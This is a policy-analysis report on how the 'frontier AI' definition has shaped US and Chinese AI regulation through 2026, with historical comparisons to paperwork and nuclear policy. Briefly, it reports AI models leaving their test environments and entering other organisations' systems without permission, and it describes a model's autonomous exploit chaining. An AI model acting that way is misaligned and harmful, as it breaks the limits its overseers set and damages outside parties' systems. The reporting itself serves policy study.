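Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model rather than a specialised hacking tool, found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

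Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as extraordinary, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported continued improvement on standard hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of one, because an attacker needs both. It judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits.

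Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The difficulty was now checking and patching them quickly enough.

Mythos was an unusual focusing event because nobody had been hurt. Anthropic announced the danger, explained its cause and offered a remedy on the same day, acting as both a problem broker and a policy entrepreneur. It had already been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The event had a clear cause and an organised group ready to use it, so it met both of Birkland's conditions for a strong effect.

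### From the announcement to the order

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test new models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website without explanation, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report that also describes growing official concern about Mythos.

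The new concern was mostly about hacking. A House Republican Policy Committee briefing warned that models could find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input". Biden's 2023 order had listed almost the same ability as its second example of a dangerous capability. The White House did not credit him for this. Its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement.

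Politico published a draft of the order on 22 May, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) points out that the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry wanted 14. The White House also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Both changes concerned the remedy and its administration, and neither broadened the harm the order addresses beyond hacking.

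### How a model becomes "covered"

The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense), acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, create a classified process for testing "advanced cyber capabilities". They also decide how capable a model must be to qualify as a "covered frontier model".
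2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with CISA and the president's advisers on cybersecurity and science, among others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

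The 30 days in the fourth step count back from the release to partners, and the order does not specify how long those partners should have the model before everyone else. People often misdescribe this step. For example, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes the 30 days as a review before public release.

NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. This moves responsibility for defining a dangerous model from a civilian standards agency towards the security services. The order does not use the word "safety", and it uses "risk" only in a phrase about protecting models from insiders.

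Developers can decline to share a model, but they have no choice about the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA may not tell a developer how it assessed a model. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objecting to a benchmark "you can't see or contest". *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified test with the EU AI Act's published criteria.

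Publishing the test could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But while the test is secret, a developer planning a training run can't predict the model's legal status, as it could with a compute threshold, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies equally. Legislators elsewhere also can't copy the threshold, as they copied California's.

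The order also says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This prevents officials from using that section to create a licensing system, but doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law.

### The export-control directive

Officials used another law within weeks. According to 高, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive in mid-June that forced the company to take two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case.

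The directive kept the Mythos series off the market only temporarily. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals through an expanded access programme with three tiers. But the episode changed what "voluntary" meant for a developer deciding whether to cooperate. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, considers the system a form of soft compliance, in which companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security.

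Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to pass clear, public rules to replace executive instructions that kept changing. The senators assumed that some models needed federal scrutiny, but disputed who should set the standards and whether they should be public.

### A framework that stayed private

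A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) explains that the framework itself is not. Although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

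Representatives of more than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. Two attendees told reporters that presidential advisers had said the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models. According to 高, the framework therefore covers only closed models. An open-weight model with Mythos's abilities would be the clearest example of the proliferation that Anderljung and colleagues feared in 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on open models, partly because defenders can use them too.

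Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wants the White House to publish the secret framework. Stan also points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Based on leaked details, an article on the AI Now Institute's website said the framework did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

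The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It had still not been published on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and depends on companies for access to their models.

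### Super intelligence and the September accord

The definition widened again in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on how companies should control frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
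- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

Mascellino links the language about hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. The June order did not address such incidents. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which in Stone's terms is an intentional causal story. By September the government also had an inadvertent causal story, in which the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

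The accord also calls for an outside audit, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 to reduce opposition. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

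On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the new term is now preferred in federal documents and communications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. AI safety advocates had avoided the term in 2023, and the president now used it for the whole technology, while "frontier" remained the word for the models that needed controls.

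| Part of the definition | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Dual-use foundation model" | "Covered frontier model" | Frontier models |
| Boundary test | Published criteria on size, breadth and dangerous capability, with a compute threshold for reporting | Classified test of cyber capability | None reported |
| Harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter systems in unintended ways |
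| Causal story | Misuse, or a model that deceives people | Criminals and foreign adversaries use powerful models | Companies fail to control or monitor their models |
| Implied remedy | Mandatory reports on training and test results | Voluntary early access for the government and trusted partners | Voluntary internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

### Four proposals for Congress

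Meanwhile, members of Congress and companies were proposing their own definitions. The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, kept much more of the earlier definition than Trump's June order did because it borrowed from state law. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was still the main frontier AI bill before Congress in October.

The draft's reliance on state law fits a strategy that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has described. According to 高, Lehane wants California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar safety laws first, so that Congress can adopt the result as a national standard instead of starting from nothing. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, but it now had a reason to help spread the definition in that bill's successor, provided that a single federal version eventually replaced the state versions.

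Anthropic's draft bill also keeps the name and a compute test, though critics dispute where it sets the threshold. Its definition of harm is close to California's and broader than the June order's, since it covers mass casualties whether they come from a cyberattack or a pathogen. The government's power to block a model would go beyond SB 53, but officials would first have to convince a court. In October, when the bill was still only a company's proposal, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had said it would rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

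The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, departs furthest from the 2023 definition. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of traits is a kind of capability test, similar to the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, but the remedy is closer to the pause that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, and it is easy to make a test too broad when nobody has built the technology yet.

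The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Both the Sanders–Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Continuity or replacement

The June order kept the earlier definition's name, "frontier," and its remedy, government testing before release. The administration had used the word since the 2025 Action Plan, but the order set the first official criterion under Trump for what counts as frontier. Testing before release had survived the change of administration through voluntary agreements, and the order made it presidential policy. By the standard used in this report, the order is stronger evidence that the definition survived than the Action Plan was,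 because officials had now attached a procedure to the words.

The order replaced training compute, the boundary test that Biden's order and three state laws had used or were about to use, with a direct measure of a dangerous ability. Critics of compute thresholds had asked for a direct measure, but they wanted one that people could examine. The order also dropped most of the harms previously considered. Howard Lutnick had included biological and chemical weapons among the risks he assigned to the federal testing body in 2025, but under the order a model that could help design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

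The narrowing may have been temporary. The September accord covers biological and chemical risks again and adds something close to loss of control, which the administration had left out of Lutnick's list. But the accord leaves companies to deal with these dangers, whereas the June order gives a government agency the power to designate models and covers only cyber capability. So far, the administration has been willing to use its own authority only for the harm that its security agencies already handle.

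### Whether ready-made definitions helped

Parts of the June order fit Kingdon's account of solutions prepared before a window opens. The government already had agreements with some developers and staff who tested models. The idea of giving selected organisations early access so they can repair their software arose closer to the event. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* says the framework closely resembles Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had been running for less than two months. The most influential ready-made proposal may therefore have been a company's release plan rather than anything researchers wrote in 2023.

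Officials had no boundary test ready and gave themselves 60 days to write one, although they could have quickly adopted California's compute-based definition. One likely reason they didn't is that Mythos alarmed them because of what it could do to software, not because of its size. The compute threshold was also associated with Biden's order. The close match between Biden's description of cyber capability and the House Republicans' is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because anyone who had read about Mythos would have described that capability in much the same way.

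An administration faced with a model that could break into every major operating system would probably have called in the NSA even without the policy terms of 2023. Existing definitions seem to have sped up the response and given it a name, but to have had less effect on whether it happened or which harm it addressed.

They mattered more in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan needed wording that companies and legislators from both parties could read, and three states were already converging on a text. Obernolte's long search for a Democratic partner suggests that the project began before the Mythos announcement, though the news may have made colleagues more willing to listen. The White House could write a definition quickly because it didn't have to publish the test or win a vote on it, but the next president could revoke that definition just as quickly.

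## How long problem definitions have lasted in other fields

Governments have used the frontier definition of the AI problem for about three years, too short a time to tell whether it will last. An older American problem definition, about government forms, lasted roughly forty years before a rival replaced it, and another, about civilian nuclear power, lasted a little over twenty.

### Federal paperwork

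Federal agencies collected little information before the New Deal. The laws of 1933 led to many new forms and surveys, and the people who had to fill them in complained. The Second World War led to many more, because officials needed data to allocate materials, control prices and run conscription. Congress responded with the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which let the Bureau of the Budget reject a form if another agency was already collecting the same data or the request was plainly improper.

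Weiss calls the thinking behind this law the "Government Intelligence" definition. In this view, officials decided what they needed to know, and most citizens who complained did not understand why the government needed it. A burden was unreasonable only if two agencies asked the same firm or household for the same information. Poor coordination caused the duplication, so the remedy was a central office that looked for it. The definition lasted until 1974, through the Korean War, several rounds of wage and price controls, and changes of party in the White House. Members of Congress occasionally attacked the forms, but nobody seriously proposed changing the system, and the Bureau approved nearly every request.

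A rival definition, "Paperwork Reduction", then took over within about six years. On this view, officials would always ask for too much information, because they benefited from it while other people had to provide it. Any question beyond what Congress required counted as an unreasonable burden, and the remedy was to make it harder for agencies to ask questions.

President Gerald Ford took up the cause partly because Congress had blocked many of his other plans for deregulation and he could act on forms himself. In March 1976 he told agencies to cut the number of forms by 10%. They did, often by stapling several short forms together, so he set the next target in hours spent filling in forms. His Democratic successor, Jimmy Carter, reissued Ford's guidelines, and in 1979 he signed an order that gave each agency a yearly budget of "burden-hours" for its questions. Five cabinet secretaries begged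 Carter not to sign the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which repealed the 1942 law and required the budget office to cut the total hours by a quarter.

No crisis caused the change, and the burden was not growing. The number of approved forms had stayed near 5,000 for 35 years, apart from short peaks during economic controls, and the hours people spent on them fell from 168 million in 1973 to 122 million in 1974. Weiss attributes the shift to the work of a few advocates at a time when Vietnam, Watergate and inflation had lowered trust in government. The new definition also suited both parties, because it let Republicans restrain federal agencies and let Democrats oppose big government without opposing any social programme. A study commission supplied a memorable figure of $100 billion a year, or about $500 per American, although nobody knew how much of that was unnecessary.

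Weiss argues that the definition had many effects beyond the orders and the Act. In official language, tax returns, census questions and grant applications all became "paperwork", and even applying for a benefit became a "burden". The burden of proof moved from people who complained that a form was excessive to the officials who wanted the information. Politicians who had ignored information policy found that it made good material for speeches. Small businesses and school officials organised against particular forms, and the budget office gained power over other departments. Policy and procedure took four to seven years to catch up with the new definition, even though it met little opposition.

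The officials who had benefited from the old definition hardly defended it. The CIA, for example, said it fully supported the aim of reducing paperwork and objected only to provisions that would affect its own work. Weiss concludes that after four decades, support for Government Intelligence was "an inch deep". The definition had lasted largely because nobody with enough influence had attacked it, so a definition's age is a poor guide to its strength.

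### Civilian nuclear power

In 1955 Americans were convinced that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous, according to *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's (1991) proposal for their book on punctuated equilibrium. In the book's account, as summarised in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), the early image of nuclear power combined lower bills, jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Once the government had committed itself, public attention fell and experts settled the details. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes a closed group of electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, each with an interest in keeping things as they were.

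Critics broke up this group by taking their safety concerns to other venues, and each new venue gave those concerns more credibility in the next. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised them at public hearings on reactor licences. Newspapers began to print more negative articles than positive ones, and more congressional committees took an interest. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which gave campaigners better access to the courts. Judges then applied the Act to licensing decisions the Commission had already made, and state and local governments used planning laws to delay new plants.

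The nuclear industry was already in trouble before the accident people remember, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power* reports that utilities ordered close to 40 reactors a year in 1973 and 1974, when the government expected 1,000 to be running by 2000. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the accident.

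Polls from the time also suggest that Baumgartner and Jones exaggerate how early the public changed its mind. Just before the accident, supporters of building more plants still outnumbered opponents by 53% to 29%, and opponents became a majority only afterwards. The favourable definition had therefore lost support among judges, legislators and utilities while most of the public still accepted it. The new image may not be the whole explanation, since scholars have long argued about how much rising construction costs contributed. Stricter safety rules can raise those costs, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

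Institutions slowed the change. Cairney writes that by the time opinion turned, the nuclear programme was too far advanced to reverse easily. The Wilson Quarterly reported that 86 plants still supplied about 14% of the country's electricity some years after the accident. Critics of pesticides also needed about ten years to break down the arrangements that officials and industry had built during the postwar enthusiasm for chemicals.

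The collapse was not permanent either. Nuclear News' *From Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that members of both parties supported nuclear power at a January 2026 House hearing on meeting rising demand for electricity, including from AI and data centres. Energy security, one of the benefits people had claimed for nuclear power in the 1950s, had become attractive again.

### Laws that outlast their ideas

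A law can survive after officials have stopped acting on the idea behind it. The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six areas of American reform for years after Congress had acted. According to Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, the reforms that last are those that destroy the old network of interests around a policy and change the politics of the issue. Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of the book by the official who ran the Clinton administration's own reform programme, goes through the cases:

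- The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks to pay for lower rates. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform.
- The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 expanded health cover for older people and charged them for it. Congress repealed it almost at once, after wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had.
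- Airline deregulation lasted because it destroyed the structure that had supported the old rules. Emissions trading for acid rain lasted long after the politicians who passed it had left.
- Procurement reform in the 1990s let officials buy everyday items with credit cards. They kept the cards, but the attempt to make them less afraid of taking risks faded, and they went back to following procedure and avoiding trouble.

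Procurement is the clearest example of rules outliving their purpose. California's frontier AI bills are nearly the reverse, since the definition survived the governor's veto of the first bill. Counting the laws still in force would not show either outcome.

In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on how long federal programmes last. A programme has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. Programmes that get through that decade are much more likely to continue unaltered. Patashnik also cited Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported than one that half of each party voted for.

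Patashnik and Zelizer cite evidence in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that laws passed when one party controls both Congress and the presidency are more likely to keep their original form. A party with full control may write a more coherent law, even if its opponents are more eager to repeal it later. Keeping the same party in power does not guarantee that a law will be protected. George H. W. Bush was vice president when the 1986 tax reform passed, but as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks that undermined it.

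Patashnik's approach has had at least one public test, and his forecast was right. Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of 'Reform'* (2010) reports that he predicted trouble for the health care overhaul then before Congress. The resulting Affordable Care Act survived ten years of Republican attacks, but lost its requirement to buy insurance and several of the cost controls its designers had thought most important.

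### What to look for in AI policy

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) provides a checklist of warning signs that a policy may not last. The cases above suggest a similar list for definitions, beginning with four mechanisms that keep a definition in use.

| Mechanism of persistence | Example | Sign to look for in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Members of Congress put language from Ford's speeches into their own bills | California amends its definition of catastrophic risk and other states make the same change |
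| Agencies and budgets | Each agency received a yearly allowance of burden-hours | A legislature gives a testing institute a permanent mandate and several years of funding for work on frontier models |
| Professional careers | Government and industry experts ran nuclear policy for two decades | Auditors whose income depends on Illinois's yearly audits lobby against repealing them |
| Measurement routines | The budget office counted approved forms from 1942 | A government publishes a yearly count of models above its compute threshold |

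Careers and measurements that depend on a problem definition protect it less than the table may suggest. Federal statisticians depended on the Government Intelligence definition, and their chief defended it in 1975 by recalling how little the government had known about energy during the oil embargo, but Congress was not persuaded. In 1968, under the old definition, the budget office had begun to record the hours people spent on forms, and that record became the main tool of the new definition. A later government could likewise use an official count of frontier models to help subsidise those models instead of making them safer.

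Copying is the mechanism with the most evidence in AI policy, because New York and Illinois have already copied much of California's text. Patashnik would add a second mechanism, investments that are hard to reverse. A company that has hired staff and built reporting systems around one definition has a reason to oppose a different one, even if it disliked the first.

Four other mechanisms wear a definition down.

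| Mechanism of decay | Example | Sign to look for in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan identification | Republicans fought the Affordable Care Act in Congress, the courts and the states | Votes on frontier AI bills begin to split by party |
| A new focusing event | Opponents of new nuclear plants became a majority after Three Mile Island | The first measure after a major incident covers a different harm or uses a different test |
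| A test that stops tracking the harm | Agencies met a target for fewer forms by stapling forms together | A model below the compute threshold contributes to a mass-casualty attack |
| An old term with new content | The Tax Reform Act stayed on the books while Congress reversed much of it | Officials apply "frontier" to measures that have nothing to do with severe harm |

Two of these signs have already appeared. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration adopted a boundary test based on hacking ability alone. At the New Delhi summit, the first of the "Frontier AI" commitments was about data on how people use AI. There is no clear party split yet, since California's SB 53 and the main federal bill have each drawn support from both parties.

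The nuclear case is also a reason to watch the courts more closely than the polls. The federal task force that Trump created to challenge state AI laws gives opponents of those laws a new way to fight them in court. A ruling that disclosure rules violate the First Amendment could weaken the definition of "frontier AI" more than a fall in public concern would.

### How far the comparison goes

Scholars chose these cases because something notable had happened in them. Weiss picked a definition that had been displaced, Patashnik picked sweeping reforms, and the eight issues that Baumgartner and Jones studied include nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco, all industries whose public image collapsed. Few people study a definition that stays unchanged in a minor statute for fifty years, or one that disappears within months. The cases can illustrate how definitions last or decay, but not how often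 either happens.

Baumgartner and Jones later tried to answer this objection with data on the whole federal budget. Cairney reports that among about 3,300 yearly changes in spending categories, 75 were increases of more than 160%. A normal distribution would produce perhaps 15 to 20 outliers of any kind. Most of the other changes were very small. Long periods of stability and sudden large changes therefore seem common across American policy. But spending can jump because of a war or a recession without anybody redefining a problem, so the budget data is weak evidence about definitions.

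The difference in timescale is a bigger difficulty. If an ordinary federal programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, it has an 86% to 88% chance of getting through its first three years intact, so lasting from 2023 to 2026 would be unremarkable. The frontier definition has faced more than ordinary risk, including a veto, a revoked executive order and an administration hostile to the word "safety", so its survival is stronger evidence that it will last than three quiet years would have been. Still, the favourable image of nuclear power was also intact in 1958, three years after the heyday of "too cheap to meter", and critics seriously challenged it about a decade later.

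AI also changes much faster than government forms did. The budget office could count forms the same way for 35 years, but the compute thresholds that governments chose in 2023 were already becoming outdated by 2026.

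## Whether others would have supplied the same definition

A definition can stay in use for decades without its first authors deserving much credit, if other people would soon have written something similar. It is easy to confuse three claims about the frontier definition of the AI problem:

1. AI safety researchers supplied the definition, or important parts of it.
2. Officials made different policy because they had it.
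3. Without these researchers, nobody would have supplied a similar definition for some time.

Each claim can be false even if the one above it is true. Officials may ignore a definition that researchers have written, or rely on one that a dozen other people were about to offer.

### What counts as evidence

Drafts and emails would be the best evidence of who supplied a definition, because they show which texts officials had in front of them. Governments rarely publish them. Participants' accounts are easier to find but less reliable, since advocates have reason to exaggerate their influence and politicians to play it down.

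Shared wording is strong evidence of borrowing when the shared detail is arbitrary. New York's amended RAISE Act repeats a sentence from California's law with one conjunction changed, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A shared phrase is much weaker evidence. A Chinese minister was talking about "frontier AI" in 2018, five years before the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. A shared list of dangers is also weak evidence, because almost anyone asked to name the worst uses of AI would mention weapons and cyberattacks.

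The American compute threshold is harder to attribute to one source. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example in July 2023, and Biden's executive order used the same figure in October. But training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25, so anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest known model would probably have chosen 10^26 too.

A text cannot have influenced an earlier one, but coming first does not prove that it influenced later ones. None of this evidence bears directly on the third claim, which is about what would have happened otherwise. The best available indirect evidence is other people's work before 2023 and the choices of governments that had less contact with these researchers.

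### Who else might have supplied it

Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, and EU legislators were debating general-purpose AI the same year. Large companies had their own reasons to prefer a narrow category. There was also a precedent for counting operations, since US export controls in the 1990s initially defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations a second, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

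Officials may also have been inclined to think about future dangers anyway. The institute cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by how closely it matches human performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the policymakers' definition might direct their attention towards future threats.

The case that the researchers were replaceable is strongest for cyber capability. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that after Anthropic announced Mythos, people in Washington were realising that they faced "actual capabilities in the here and now" rather than conjecture. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos and an OpenAI model could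 endanger his country's critical infrastructure. Security agencies routinely look for such threats and did not need a paper from 2023 to recognise this one.

But each of these alternatives would have led to a different definition. "Foundation model" covers many harmless systems, the early European debate was mostly about ordinary harms and fairness to small companies, and a security agency worried about hacking may overlook pathogens. Somebody would probably have proposed a special category for the most advanced models before long, but they would have been much less likely to combine it with loss of control and a duty to publish a safety plan.

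### China as a test

China has its own regulators, AI companies and political priorities, so similar ideas there might be evidence that the definition was bound to appear. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) claims that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risks.

Chinese regulators independently adopted one part of the remedy. From August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, they required providers of many public chatbots and similar services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But these rules addressed a different harm. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers had to show, among other things, that their models upheld "core socialist values".

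Warnings about loss of control came later. TC260, a Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, has published three non-binding frameworks on AI safety. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes itself as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. It warns that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times.

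In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version also had much more on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They think its main audience was domestic, partly because officials released it during China's cybersecurity week and not at the UN meetings a week later. That makes it less likely that the warnings were only for show. The Communist Party also has its own reason to worry about AI escaping human control, since the party would lose control of it too.

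The third version, which Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates to 14 September 2026, still differs from Western laws. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Training compute is not one of the three factors. The framework also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the AI supply chain, an idea unlikely to have come from Washington.

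But Chinese officials had seen the frontier definition before TC260 wrote any of this, because their government had signed the Bletchley Declaration ten months before the first framework. Personal contacts were also close. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) recounts that Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded a series of dialogues on AI safety in October 2023. The group has since met five times, including in Beijing and Shanghai.

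Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, on a 2025 conference in Shanghai, reports that Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control of self-improving AI. Western essays on the subject also circulate freely in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* cites Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into regulation. The idea could plausibly have reached TC260 this way, but this does not establish that TC260 took its wording from abroad.

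Chinese laboratories borrowed more openly. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. One of its recommended tests for biological risk is WMDP-Bio, which the Center for AI Safety helped create. The laboratory's companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes its work as "aligning with governance frameworks specifically designed for frontier AI models".

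Concordia AI then wrote a version for open-weight models with Z.AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, the EU's Code of Practice, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, as well as TC260.

Tse and colleagues adapted these sources. They want dangerous abilities to trigger precautions at a lower level for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can download. They also leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

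Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies like those that companies promised in Seoul. They describe such policies as already common among leading AI companies and increasingly popular with governments elsewhere. Their proposal is evidence against Chinese regulators arriving at this remedy fully independently, because regulators who had developed it themselves would not need it recommended to them.

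China is an imperfect comparison. Its regulators adopted testing before release without much help from Western safety researchers, and they had their own reasons to fear losing control. But its published safety framework appears to be borrowed from abroad, and not everyone found the compute threshold an obvious choice.

### Few sponsors and overlapping networks

Few people or organisations anywhere supported published safety frameworks early on. The Frontier Model Forum traces the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, wrote an introduction to it. Others were calling for tests, audits or licences, but testing a model does not require a company to publish the level of danger at which it would stop.

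Few government officials treated loss of control as a concern, either. Schiff found that US strategy documents from before 2021 hardly mentioned such warnings, and Howard Lutnick left it off his list of risks in 2025. His list is probably the best American evidence of which risks officials choose when they are under no obligation to safety researchers. By September 2026, however, AI agents had broken into outside systems, and the White House accord covered something close to loss of control. Without the researchers, American officials might have taken up the concern about three years later than they did.

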